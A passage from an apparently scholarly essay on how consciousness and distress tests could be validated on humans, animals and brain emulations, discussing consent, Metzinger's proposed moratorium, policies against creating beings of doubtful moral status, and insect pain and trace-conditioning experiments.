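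The revision in step 4 stops the procedure from merely repeating the intuitions it began with. Bayne and colleagues compare it to the history of the thermometer. People judged early thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, then came to trust the instruments enough to correct that sense. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that the cellar's temperature hardly changes.

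Sometimes two tests disagree about the same subject. A patient might imagine playing tennis on request but show no sign of following the plot of a film. Doctors should first ask whether the failure means anything, since the patient may be deaf. If it does, they can weigh the error rates. Suppose that the command test detects 25% of conscious patients and wrongly passes 1% of unconscious ones, while the film test detects 60% and wrongly passes 5%. These numbers are made up. If the tests make their mistakes independently, a pass on the first and a failure on the second multiply the odds that the patient is conscious by

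$$\frac{0.25}{0.01} \times \frac{1 - 0.60}{1 - 0.05} \approx 25 \times 0.42 \approx 10.5$$

A patient who started with a 50% chance of being conscious now has about a 91% chance. Passing the command test counts for more than failing the film test because hardly any unconscious patients pass the command test, while many conscious patients fail the film test. Doctors can roughly estimate these rates for patients, but they would be guessing for flies.

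Even in humans, agreement among tests suggests that they measure the same thing, but not that this thing is consciousness. It could be wakefulness or the ability to report. McKilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that both refining measurements by repeated correction and testing theories face serious difficulties in this field.

A more pressing objection, according to Bayne and colleagues, is that consciousness might have one basis in humans and another elsewhere. A search that begins with humans would then tend to find only human-like experience. They answer that nobody has evidence of several bases yet, and that measures of brain complexity work across sleep, anaesthesia and coma. This is encouraging for patients but matters less for emulations, because all of that evidence comes from living human brains.

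### Chopra's human-first method

Bayne and colleagues would let researchers apply a test to animals or machines before finishing the work in humans. *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness* (Chopra, 2026) sets a stricter order for claims about AI systems. Chopra proposes that researchers pick one measurable aspect of human experience, such as visual awareness, build a model that predicts when people will report it, and check the predictions on people. They would apply the model to AI systems only as their confidence in it grows, and then look in those systems for surprising effects that the model predicts. Chopra compares this to the search for water on distant planets. Astronomers can't collect a sample, so they learn on Earth which pattern of light indicates water and then look for that pattern through a telescope.

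Chopra sets no fixed threshold for when a theory can be applied beyond humans. A theory earns these "extrapolation rights" gradually, mainly through successful predictions that nobody would otherwise have expected. He compares this to the 1919 observation of starlight bending near the Sun, which persuaded physicists because the amount of bending matched general relativity's prediction and not Newton's. For consciousness, he imagines a theory predicting that stimulating a certain brain region at a certain frequency will make people see red when shown green.

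A successful prediction raises the odds on a theory more when the result would be surprising if the theory were false. Success multiplies the odds by the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A positive test changes the odds that a subject is conscious in the same way. Suppose a theory has a 2% chance of being true, and the finding that attention affects awareness has a 95% probability under the theory and 90% under its rivals. Success multiplies the odds by 1.06, and ten such independent successes would raise the theory's probability to 3.4%. Now suppose the colour swap has an 80% probability under the theory and 0.1% under its rivals. That one success multiplies the odds by 800 and raises the theory's probability from 2% to about 94%.

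Yet even this success might not justify applying the theory to an emulation. One theory might say that experience depends on a certain pattern of signalling, and another that it depends on that pattern in living cells. The two make the same predictions about every human, so no experiment on ordinary human brains can favour either, but they disagree about whether an emulation with the same pattern would have experiences. Chopra replies that if living cells matter in some detectable way, predictions will start to fail when researchers apply the theory to machines, and if they matter in no detectable way, no method could reveal it. This is fair as a defence against other methods, but it means that surprising successes in humans do much more to justify applying a theory to a living mouse than to an emulated one.

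Chopra also considers starting with animals, whose consciousness might be simpler. He prefers humans because it is harder to deny that other people have experiences, and because people can describe theirs. These descriptions can be wrong, so he would treat them as noisy measurements and check them against behaviour, brain recordings and the effects of interventions such as anaesthesia. A model that passed these checks could give grounds for attributing experience to animals with similar brains.

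Validating tests on humans first could take a long time. Chopra thinks no current theory has enough support for confident claims about AI, so he recommends caution in proportion to how many human-validated indicators a system satisfies, leaning towards moral consideration where the evidence is unclear. Schons forecasts that a mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s. If Chopra's rule covered emulations, a detailed mouse emulation would probably qualify for some protection long before anyone had a validated test for it.

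### The exchange over animals

Bayne and colleagues left open how to rank populations by their distance from healthy adults. A newborn baby is more closely related to them than an octopus is, but an adult octopus might be closer in some mental abilities. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, a 2024 letter to the same journal, Brown, Paul and Birch argued that the first phase should include a wide range of animals. The strategy depends on seeing which tests agree, and the animal literature offers many tests that researchers can apply to young and adult animals of many species.

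The letter also criticised a chart in the original article that showed which tests might suit which subjects. The chart listed the complexity index as potentially usable on AI systems but not on birds, and covert command following as more promising in AI than in monkeys. Brown and colleagues thought this implied that researchers should study coma patients and AI before other animals, which they called a "massive misstep". They expected critics to object that animal tests measure learning or decision-making rather than consciousness, and replied that clinical tests face the same doubt, since the complexity index might track wakefulness or coma rather than experience itself.

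Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, replied that they had never put animals last. They had placed closely related animals next to the consensus cases, alongside infants and unresponsive patients, and AI systems further away. The chart showed where each test could work, not the order in which to study populations.

They also pointed out that researchers had first validated every test in the letter on humans. For example, rapid eye movements in a sleeping animal suggest dreaming only because people with similar eye movements during sleep have reported dreams. If healthy adults take priority over other subjects, some animals presumably take priority over others. Brown and colleagues wanted to include "a wide range" of animals, which suggests leaving some out. Few people would assume that placozoans, tiny animals without neurons, are conscious.

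The claim that every test began with humans is convincing for dreaming but less so for some other tests. Negro and Mudrik list motivational trade-offs, in which an animal weighs a reward against something harmful, as a test designed mainly for animals. But this test's history gives another reason to start with humans. Even the worm *C. elegans* passes, and the philosopher Liz Irvine concluded that the test must be invalid because such a simple animal cannot be conscious. Someone more open to worm consciousness could treat the same result as evidence that worms are conscious, and worms cannot settle the disagreement by reporting whether they are.

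Little of the dispute remains. Both groups treat healthy adults as the reference point and want to study animals early. They seem to differ over how many species to include in the first round and how much animal results should count against a test that works in humans. Suppose a test agrees with all the others in people but with none of them in rats, bees and octopuses. Under Bayne and colleagues' approach, it is natural to conclude that the test doesn't work in species that far from humans. Brown and colleagues have more reason to suspect that it was measuring something peculiar to humans all along, such as the ability to report.

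Both suspicions are reasonable, and researchers need both kinds of subject to decide between them. In healthy adults, language, memory, attention and a large cortex occur together, so a test that responds to any one of them can look like a test for consciousness. Animals have these features in different combinations, so testing them can reveal the mistake. But a set of tests that agreed only in animals could be measuring general learning ability, and researchers couldn't tell without human reports.

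*How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, a preprint that extends the strategy, proposes that researchers state how similar each pair of populations is on several dimensions, and use this to decide how much evidence from one counts in the other. For emulations, the dimensions conflict. An emulated human resembles a living human in wiring but not in material, whereas a living mouse resembles one more in material than in wiring. The human-first view therefore supports starting calibration with living humans, but doesn't settle whether emulated humans or living mice should come next.

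### Why a volunteer might come before an emulated mouse

A human can agree to be emulated, and a working emulation of that person could describe what it was like. Neither is possible with a fly or a mouse. Someone who accepts the human-first view might therefore want to emulate a volunteer before running painful experiments on emulated mammals.

Ethics committees generally reject experiments on people who cannot consent if people who can would serve just as well. The same reasoning favors validating the tests on humans before animals. A volunteer could specify in advance which experiments to allow, how long each may last, and when to stop. The volunteer's emulation could also ask to stop at any time.

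A human volunteer could also provide richer evidence than a mouse. Before the scan, researchers could spend weeks recording how the volunteer rated mild burns, itches and moods. They could then give the emulation equivalent inputs and ask it whether they felt the same. With an emulated mouse, researchers would have to infer any feelings from squeals, avoidance and neural activity, probably over many more painful trials. If emulated mice can suffer, thousands of such trials might cause more suffering than a few short sessions with an emulated person who could end them by asking.

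This argument applies only to some animals and some experiments, so it gives no reason to postpone work on today's virtual flies. Human emulation also cannot come before all mouse emulation, because builders will need practice on mammals, and Schons expects a human emulation at least a decade after a mouse. At most, the argument supports running emulated mice briefly and gently, and delaying the distress experiments until a human volunteer has gone first.

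The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a smaller experiment that wouldn't require emulating a whole person. Surgeons would replace one part of a volunteer's brain, such as an area that processes colour, with a chip that does the same job. The volunteer would then check whether colours still looked the same. Nobody can build such a chip yet, but if someone could, the volunteer would remain a living person who had consented on their own behalf. However, a perfect replacement would send the rest of the brain exactly the signals it expects, so the volunteer would probably report seeing colour even if the experience had gone.

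### What could go wrong for the copy

A failed human emulation could be far worse than a failed mouse emulation. Scanning destroys the brain, and Sandberg told Live Science that scanning a living volunteer would amount to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. Researchers could avoid this by scanning people who had consented before dying of other causes. Flawed early scans would be harder to avoid, and Sandberg expects them to produce brain-damaged emulations. He considers a suffering human emulation as bad as a suffering human. He also warned in a Gizmodo interview that an emulation might have an existence not worth experiencing or be unable to express its wishes. An emulation unable to express its wishes could not report distress or ask to stop, so the volunteer would lose these advantages over a mouse.

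Emulating humans early would also make a bad scan more likely, because the builders would have had less practice. In the earlier illustrative calculation, severe distress had a 20% chance and a value of −100, so a good run had to be worth more than 25 to justify proceeding without a test. If inexperience raised the chance of distress to 50%, a good run would have to be worth more than 100.

Consent is also a weaker justification than it seems, because the person who signs the form may not be the one who undergoes the experiments. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation cannot accept or reject being created. Whoever controls its hardware can alter it, delete it or deny it anything it needs, and it may remain this dependent for its whole existence. People who board a plane choose to make themselves vulnerable to others, whereas an emulation of an adult would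 have a small child's dependence imposed on it, despite having an adult's abilities.

Whether a volunteer's consent covers their emulation depends partly on whether the copy is the same person. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists that question among those to settle before the technology matures. If the copy is the same person, the volunteer has consented for themselves, as a patient does before surgery, but if it is someone new, the volunteer has signed up another person for painful experiments. In either case, the copy would remember agreeing and would start with the volunteer's values, so the volunteer's consent is good evidence of what the copy would accept, and better evidence than anyone has for a mouse. The copy may still change its mind once it discovers what being an emulation is like.

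Martine Rothblatt, in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, argues that nobody consents to being born and that someone else can consent for a new digital mind, as an ethics committee does for patients who cannot decide. She also suggests putting the mind into a "sleep mode" if a problem appears, which would be less final than deleting it. But accepting consent by committee weakens the case for using a human, since a committee could protect an emulated mouse's interests too. Rothblatt also requires whoever consents to put the new mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success, and a committee would struggle to claim it had done so for an emulation created to study distress.

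An accurate emulation of a person who talks about pain will also talk about pain, because it copies the dynamics that produce the person's speech, and it might do so without feeling anything. A volunteer's emulation might therefore contribute little to calibrating a consciousness test, but it would be more useful for calibrating a distress monitor. Anyone who already assumed that the emulation was sentient could learn a great deal if it said that its hands burned, or that it felt much worse than the volunteer had expected.

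Living volunteers avoid these difficulties. They can agree to brief, mild pain, describe it and leave the study, and nobody has to copy them. Their results would help with emulated animals only if researchers chose measurements that they could repeat on those animals. Command following is useless with a fly because it requires language. The complexity index looks more promising because an experimenter could disturb an emulated brain and compress the recorded response in the same way. But the passing score comes from signals recorded through a human skull, so researchers would need another way to set one for a fly.

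## The case against creating emulated animals for this purpose

Some philosophers would prefer that nobody create emulated animals, at least until people understand suffering much better, whereas supporters of animals-first and humans-first testing mostly disagree about when to test them. Another objection is that an emulated mouse may add very little to the data about consciousness that living animals and human patients already supply.

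### Creating a being to learn whether it suffers

A team can calibrate a distress monitor on an emulated mouse only by harming the mouse. It needs recordings of the mouse in both a bad state and a neutral one, so it has to cause the bad state. If the mouse is sentient, the team has created an animal in order to hurt it. If the mouse isn't sentient, the team has hurt nobody, but it has also recorded no distress and has tuned its monitor to something else.

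Creating an emulated mouse to develop consciousness tests is much harder to justify morally than checking an unresponsive patient for pain. The patient already exists and may get painkillers if the test is positive, whereas the mouse would exist only for the experiment, and any benefit would go to human emulations built years later.

An emulated mouse with a badly copied brain might be in distress that no experimenter intended, even if the consciousness test only involves showing it a grey screen and looking for signs of experience.

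Scientists who grow cerebral organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue made from stem cells, face the same problem. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers deliberately making a conscious organoid to find out where consciousness begins, so that scientists could keep later organoids below that point. A few organoids might suffer so that many others would not, which is similar to the reasoning behind the ordering argument.

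McKeown rejects the plan, mainly because he doubts that scientists who found the threshold where suffering begins could stay below it. He expects useful models of brain disorders to need sensory inputs and sometimes induced stress. He would continue the medical research and accept the risk of suffering for the sake of treatments, though he concedes that critics could fairly call this speciesism. His doubt also applies to emulations, since finding the threshold would protect them only if people were willing to stop there.

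### A ban until 2050

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes the most sweeping proposal. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without a very good reason, and that conscious machines could add an enormous amount, perhaps irreversibly, because they might come to outnumber humans. Nobody can estimate this risk without a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to estimate it.

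Metzinger also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who gives the two equal weight could accept a risk of suffering for a large enough gain, and would find the case for a ban weaker.

He pairs the ban with a duty to do research that could end it early or extend it. As a start, he proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
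- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own.
- That self-model includes states with negative value, which the system wants to end.
- The self-model is "transparent", meaning that the system doesn't experience it as a model and so can't distance itself from what it contains.

Metzinger thinks that blocking any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering, though he does not claim that meeting all four guarantees it. For example, engineers might build a conscious machine that always experiences its self-model as a mere representation.

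This solution doesn't help a team studying distress in emulated mice. An accurate copy of a mouse would presumably meet whichever of the four conditions the mouse meets. Engineers could remove one of the conditions, but that would also remove what the team wanted to study.

Metzinger writes about conscious machines in general, but his proposed ban applies to any non-biological hardware, so it would cover an emulation that might be conscious. A team testing an emulated mouse for consciousness would clearly be knowingly risking the creation of a conscious animal, since that possibility is its reason for running the test. A team that built the same mouse to study vision, and never considered whether it might be conscious, could deny knowing of any risk. To avoid penalising the more careful team, regulators would have to define the risk by features of the emulation, such as its size and accuracy,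 rather than by what its builders believe.

Metzinger warns that his own research programme could lead to a "diabolic dialectic" in which the work needed to prevent artificial suffering produces the first case of it. He also cites the writer Magnus Vinding's warning that a better understanding of suffering would help malicious people cause it. For example, someone who wanted to torment an emulation could adjust its inputs until a distress monitor gave its highest reading.

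*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Any critics of a ban who believe that machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer can't use that belief to defend emulating animals first, because if no emulation can suffer, nobody needs to practise detecting suffering in one.

A more promising reply is that a few emulated mice in one laboratory are far from the explosion of suffering that Metzinger fears, which would require mass copying. The main question about a small testing programme is therefore whether it makes mass suffering more or less likely later. Metzinger's argument doesn't settle this, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the programme.

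### Beings of doubtful status

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, recommend avoiding the creation of AI systems if it is unclear whether they would deserve the same moral consideration as humans, a policy they call the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. Once such a system exists, people who treat it as an equal might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while people who don't might be enslaving or killing beings that matter as much as humans do.

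This policy would rule out human emulations as doubtful cases, but not emulated mice, because nobody thinks that a mouse has the moral status of a human. Schwitzgebel and Garza say they are unsure whether a similar policy should apply to AI systems comparable to non-human vertebrates, since people already disagree so much about what humans owe to real ones. They don't discuss systems comparable to insects.

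Schwitzgebel has worded the policy more broadly elsewhere. *AI systems must not confuse users* advises against creating any AI system whose moral standing is unclear, which would cover an emulated mouse and perhaps a detailed fly. Schwitzgebel's July book draft, *Humanlike* (2026), asks people to "minimize" the creation of such systems. That could allow a few test animals if they prevented the creation of many more beings with unclear moral standing.

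The argument for the policy is also weaker for animals. Giving a robot full human rights could lead to human deaths, but treating an emulated mouse as if it were sentient would require much smaller sacrifices. Researchers would have to keep runs short, use virtual painkillers and perhaps abandon some experiments. These precautions are reasonable even for a mouse that may feel nothing, so the main remaining danger is that researchers won't take them.

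Schwitzgebel and Garza want scientists to reduce the number of doubtful cases by studying consciousness. In their earlier *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, they call a good theory of consciousness a moral imperative if AI keeps becoming more sophisticated. This advice would conflict with their policy against building doubtful beings if scientists could develop such a theory only by building them. The less scientists can learn from beings that already exist, the more serious the conflict is.

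### The cost of getting an emulation to work

Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss brain emulations in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue for a strong presumption against creating systems that merit moral consideration and then aligning them, or shaping their goals to fit human values. They want developers to resolve the ethical problems before creating such systems. In their view, a system merits moral consideration if, on the evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. An accurate emulation of a mouse would very likely meet this standard, even if most experts doubted that it was conscious.

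A story set in 2080 illustrates the danger. A company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys starts building Emma, a human emulation, from thousands of volunteers' brain scans. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing while engineers adjust her by trial and error. Once she can think clearly, the engineers erase her memories, trick her into believing she has escaped, and use fear and stress to remove unwanted thoughts. By then, scientists have strong evidence that an accurate emulation would be conscious. Employees who raise concerns tend to leave the company, and the public mostly ignores the evidence.

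In Bradley and Saad's story, the company emulates animals first and has good science, but neither helps Emma. Although they don't offer the story as a forecast, it gives some reason to doubt the last premise of the ordering argument, that people would act on what they learned.

In the story, the company had gone through the same kind of trial and error with its animals. A real team would probably have to run many faulty mouse emulations before it had one good enough to test, and a faulty emulation could be worse off than a working one. A team that commissioned the emulation in order to test it would be responsible for the faulty versions as well.

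Bradley and Saad's objections to inflicting suffering and to wrongful destruction are relevant to an emulated mouse. Some of their other concerns are not, because nobody would need to align a mouse and it can't be brainwashed about its deepest values.

*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* points out that preventing digital suffering doesn't require a complete ban. A regulator could permit only digital minds whose experiences people have some independent way to infer, and require developers to keep them out of states associated with suffering. An accurate human emulation might qualify. If engineers could in principle turn a healthy person's brain into the emulation through small replacements that preserved how it worked, it would be strange for the person's experience to change drastically without their noticing. People know much less about what a mouse feels, so they could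 infer less about an emulated mouse's experience from the same reasoning. Deliberately causing distress in an emulation of any species would break the rule.

### What living subjects can already show

Emulated animals should be credited only with what they add to research on living subjects. In the earlier illustration, a test with an 80% chance of working on human emulations was worth about 1.9 per emulation to a developer with 10 to gain. If research on living subjects alone could produce a test with a 75% chance, emulated animals would add only about 0.6 of that value. If it could reach only 60%, the developer would have no use for the resulting test, so emulated animals would add the full 1.9.

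The table compares what each kind of subject can contribute.

| Question | Evidence from living subjects | What an emulated animal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a marker match what people say they feel? | Reports from awake adults | Nothing, because flies and mice can't report |
| Does it disappear when consciousness does? | Anaesthetised and brain-injured people; anaesthetised animals | Little, unless the model includes the effects of drugs or injury |
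| Do painkillers remove it? | Injured animals with and without treatment | Comparisons from identical starting states |
| Which neurons produce it? | Brain injuries in people; control of selected neurons in animals | Control of every neuron in the model |
| Does it survive the move to a computer? | None directly | Direct evidence |
| How much detail can a model lose before the marker disappears? | None directly | Direct evidence |
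| Does the emulation feel anything? | None directly | No direct evidence |

Living subjects are clearly better for the first two questions. Researchers can measure a marker in one person before, during and after anaesthesia, then ask what the person remembers. This report is imperfect evidence, because the person may have had an experience and forgotten it. Researchers can also study people with brain injuries who show one sign of consciousness without another that normally accompanies it, such as patients who can't move but pass the command-following test.

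An emulation would give cleaner data on the questions about painkillers and neurons, but researchers would still have to check the findings on living mice. If silencing a group of emulated neurons removes a marker of distress, the cause could be an error in the model. Researchers could use emulated mice to decide which experiments were worth doing on living ones, and so experiment on fewer animals.

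The strongest argument for emulating animals is that it would test whether signs of consciousness found in living animals also appear in a computer emulation. Suppose hurt mice show a particular rhythm of brain activity. An emulation that accurately reproduces their neural activity will show the rhythm too, almost by definition, so finding it would mainly confirm that the emulation is accurate. If the rhythm is missing, either the emulation is inaccurate or the rhythm depends on something the builders left out. Researchers would want to know about either problem before relying on the rhythm to protect a human emulation.

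Researchers could learn some of what an animal emulation would teach them without running one. Many brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, so researchers can tell from the design alone that these scans would have nothing to measure in a model without blood vessels. They could check whether their software calculates a marker of consciousness correctly by giving it recordings from living mice. To find out how much detail a marker needs, they could start with a small circuit or with one of the existing fly models in which most neurons stay silent.

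The remaining markers depend on the state of a whole, fairly accurate brain, and distress is probably one of them. Emulating a mammal would add the most information about these markers, but creating one to study them is also hardest to justify.

### When other people build the emulations

Defenders of testing can reply that people will emulate animals whatever ethicists advise. Engineers want emulations of small brains for their own reasons, and hobbyists already work on virtual flies. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, expects people to create thousands or millions of AI systems that might be conscious before anyone knows whether they are. Bradley and Saad concede that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating such systems.

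Metzinger's experience suggests that a ban would be hard to get. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and reports that the group removed artificial suffering and two other speculative risks from its final documents. He blames this mainly on industry lobbyists, who saw discussion of such risks as a threat to their marketing. He concludes that most of the responsibility falls on researchers.

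If other people are going to create emulated animals anyway, refusing to study them protects none of them. This is a good reason to study emulations that already exist, and the advice against creating doubtful beings doesn't rule it out. It is also the easiest research to defend morally when someone will act on the results by stopping a run or switching on a virtual painkiller, because the test might then help the emulated mouse, much as it might help the unresponsive patient.

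With software, however, it is less clear what counts as an existing animal. A fly emulation saved on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. Researchers can analyse recordings of runs others have already made without causing any new experience, and they can add measurements to a run that was going to happen anyway. But if they restart the saved fly or start extra copies to try out a test, they are responsible for anything the flies feel during those runs. Even a scrambled fly used as a control could be a new moral patient, and scrambling might make its experiences worse.

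Researchers should therefore ask whether a study needs a new emulation, how much extra running time it needs, and what states the emulation would be in during that time. Builders could reduce the need for extra runs by saving and sharing complete recordings of the runs they do.

The reply does little to justify creating more subjects. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that precaution may have to give way if designers are forced to choose among horrible options, but a rival's plan to build an emulated mouse doesn't force a testing team to build another. To justify building one, the team would have to show that the rival's mouse was unsuitable for some important test and that the test was worth the additional risk.

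The claim that animal emulations will be made anyway is weakest for mammals, which are more likely to suffer. It is plausible for flies, since maps of their brains are public and hobbyists can run the models at home. But a mouse emulation might cost $1 billion, which only a few organisations could afford, so funders and governments could still prevent it. A testing programme that paid part of that cost would help create the emulation.

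Studying someone else's emulations risks helping their owner protect its reputation. The company in Bradley and Saad's story does this by partnering with prestigious academic institutions. A real company could use a testing programme the same way, especially if the testers had no power to stop a run.

### Emulated mice in place of living ones

A second reply is that emulated animals could spare living ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) recounts a talk in which Sandberg suggested that a perfect software copy would be "the ideal lab animal". This fits the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement, which animal researchers adopted decades ago to limit suffering. But Sandberg also asks whether an experiment too painful for a living animal might be too painful for its copy. Since nobody can tell, he wants ethical rules for virtual lab animals too.

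Whether replacing living animals with emulated ones reduces suffering depends on how many emulations replace each animal. Suppose an emulated mouse is one-fifth as likely to be sentient as a living mouse, and would suffer just as much in an experiment if it were. Replacing one living mouse with one run of the emulation then cuts the expected suffering by 80%. Five runs would cause as much expected suffering as the living mouse, and a thousand would cause 200 times as much. Repeated runs are one of the main attractions of emulated subjects, so a laboratory would have to limit them strictly to be confident of reducing suffering.

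Replacing animals with emulations would also not save any animals at first, because builders need to map the brains of dead mice and record from living ones to check the emulation. The most useful substitute for a mouse would be a very accurate copy, which is also the kind of emulation most likely to be sentient, if any are.

Even so, this reply, unlike the one about inevitability, can justify creating new subjects. If a laboratory is about to perform a painful experiment on living mice and would learn as much from a few runs of an emulation, creating the emulation could be the better choice.

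The argument that emulations can replace living animals in research rarely applies to experiments designed to develop consciousness tests. Researchers have to compare emulated mice with living ones to learn whether a marker of consciousness carries over to an emulation, so the emulated mice add to the number of subjects instead of replacing any.

A laboratory that had switched to emulated mice for other painful experiments would still need a distress monitor. Without one, it couldn't tell whether the switch had reduced suffering or only moved it onto a computer. Researchers could develop the monitor using recordings from those experiments, without creating or hurting any additional mice.

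## Tests that could be run on an emulated fly or mouse

Researchers already test living flies and mice for signs of pain, fear and awareness, and they could try many of the same tests on an emulation. But they would learn nothing about an emulated fly's experience if it failed a test because its builders left out a hormone, or passed because a programmer supplied the behaviour.

### Criteria from animal research

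Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, reviewed more than 300 studies of six insect orders. They used the eight criteria that Birch's team had drawn up for its government review of octopuses and crabs:

1. The animal has nociceptors, sensory cells that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
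3. Signals from the nociceptors reach those regions.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals that its own body makes, change its responses to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward.
6. It protects an injury in a flexible way, for example by tending the wound.
7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

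Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria, which counts as strong evidence of pain under the framework. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but research was missing for many insects and criteria, and there was almost none on the eighth criterion.

*Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) treats each criterion that an animal meets as raising the likelihood of pain. This reasoning applies less well to emulations, because an accurate copy of a fly automatically meets the first three criteria, which describe anatomy. Researchers have to run the emulation to check the other five.

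Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, lists eight features that make a test more convincing. Three concern resemblance to humans. The behaviour should be more than a simple reflex, it should depend on consciousness in humans, and the animal should show the same contrast that humans show between conscious and unconscious perception. Dung knew of only one study with such a contrast. In that study, a cue flashed on the side of a screen opposite where a target would appear. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, people and rhesus monkeys learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds, people didn't notice it, and both species were slower than usual.

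Theories of consciousness also suggest that a test is better if passing it requires selective attention, combining information from many parts of the brain, or some awareness of one's own uncertainty. Dung further recommends that researchers compare stimuli that people would and wouldn't notice while changing the stimulus as little as possible, for example by "masking" an image with another one shown immediately afterwards. Finally, they should check whether different markers appear and disappear together.

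Dung also recommends trying each test on subjects that are almost certainly unconscious, a check that Mason and Lavery developed. Such subjects include plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain and people under anaesthesia. Some of them show avoidance, flight or crying out, so these behaviours are poor markers of consciousness. Dung doesn't think it matters much if an unconscious machine could pass a test, since an ingenious engineer can build one to pass almost any test. That is reasonable for living animals, which share ancestry with humans. With an emulation, researchers have to take seriously the possibility that an unconscious machine is passing, so they should also try every test on the simulated body without the brain.

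### Learning across a gap

An animal can learn that a signal predicts a punishment. In delay conditioning the signal and the punishment overlap, while in trace conditioning a gap separates them. To learn across the gap, the brain must keep some record of the signal after it ends. *Trace conditioning in insects* (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013) calls this record a stimulus trace. Dung considers trace conditioning a better marker of consciousness than most because experiments suggest that people manage it only when they consciously perceive the stimuli. But it isn't decisive, since Mason and Lavery report some forms of it in subjects presumed unconscious.

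Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, glued flies to pins inside a small spherical screen. They showed each fly an upright or inverted letter T, followed by an infrared laser that warmed its body to 35°C. The other version of the letter came without heat. After seven training trials, the fly could steer towards either shape for 20 seconds, and the team scored its learning as

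$$P = \frac{t_{\text{safe}} - t_{\text{heat}}}{t_{\text{safe}} + t_{\text{heat}}}$$

where the two times are how long the fly faced the safe shape and the punished one. A score of 0 means no preference, and a positive score means that the fly learned.

Flies learned across gaps of up to about 20 seconds between an image and the outcome it predicted. Gentle puffs of air during training disrupted this learning, but even stronger or longer puffs left delay conditioning intact. Mammals show the same pattern, which suggests that learning across a gap requires something like attention. Using images also avoids a common source of false results. An odour can linger in the apparatus and fill the gap (*Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*).

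Grover and colleagues traced the learning to ring-shaped neurons near the centre of the fly's brain. As training went on, these neurons stayed active for longer after the image disappeared. Flies without the dopamine receptor Dop2R there had trouble learning when a gap separated the image from the heat, but not when the two overlapped. *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (2026) found that flies learn in later trials when there is a gap, and that their dopamine neurons develop activity during the gap that anticipates the punishment.

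To take this test, an emulated fly would need vision, a way of sensing heat, synapses that change with experience, dopamine, and neural activity that continues after the image disappears. The Shiu brain model can't learn, and Minnick and colleagues' learning rule works only when an odour and a punishment coincide. Their rule also acts in the mushroom body, which Grover and colleagues could silence without harming performance on the visual task. An odour version might suit the model better, since *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* reports that learning across a gap changes cells in the mushroom body.

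The model's neurons couldn't hold on to the signal either. Their slower time constant is 20 milliseconds, so during a five-second gap any leftover voltage would shrink by a factor of

$$e^{5000/20} = e^{250} > 10^{108}$$

Only activity that kept circulating through the network could survive the gap. A programmer could get around this by giving each synapse a slowly fading memory, $E$, of its recent activity, $x$:

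$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{E}{\tau_E} + x(t)$$

The punishment would then change the synapse in proportion to the remaining $E$. If $\tau_E$ were 10 seconds, about 14% of $E$ would remain after a 20-second gap, which might be enough for the fly to learn.

Such a fly would pass because of one added equation. Air puffs could reveal this, because they disturb the activity that a living fly uses to bridge the gap between the stimuli but would barely affect $E$. An emulation that learns across the gap equally well with and without puffs has probably passed for the wrong reason. A failure means little unless the emulation can learn when the stimuli overlap.

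A more demanding version is unlimited associative learning. Bayne and colleagues describe it as learning about unfamiliar combinations of stimuli across a time gap, and revising what was learned when circumstances change. Brown and colleagues object that this is a theory about a whole set of abilities, not a single test. That breadth is useful for emulations because a programmer would be less likely to produce all the abilities by accident. A mouse emulation would also need a hippocampus, which vertebrates require for the usual tasks with a time gap, so this test could not be run on a model of a single column of visual cortex.

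### Lasting states after a threat

Fear outlasts its trigger for longer than a reflex does. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) looked for something like fear in flies by repeatedly passing a shadow over them. The flies ran faster, jumped and sometimes froze, and they did so more as the shadows continued. Flies that were feeding left their food and took some time to return, and they stayed away longer after more shadows.

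The researchers could reproduce this behaviour by assuming a single hidden quantity that each shadow increases and that then drains away. Suppose it drains with a time constant $\tau$ and the fly returns to its food once the quantity falls from its starting level $S_0$ to a threshold $\theta$. The delay is

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{S_0}{\theta}$$

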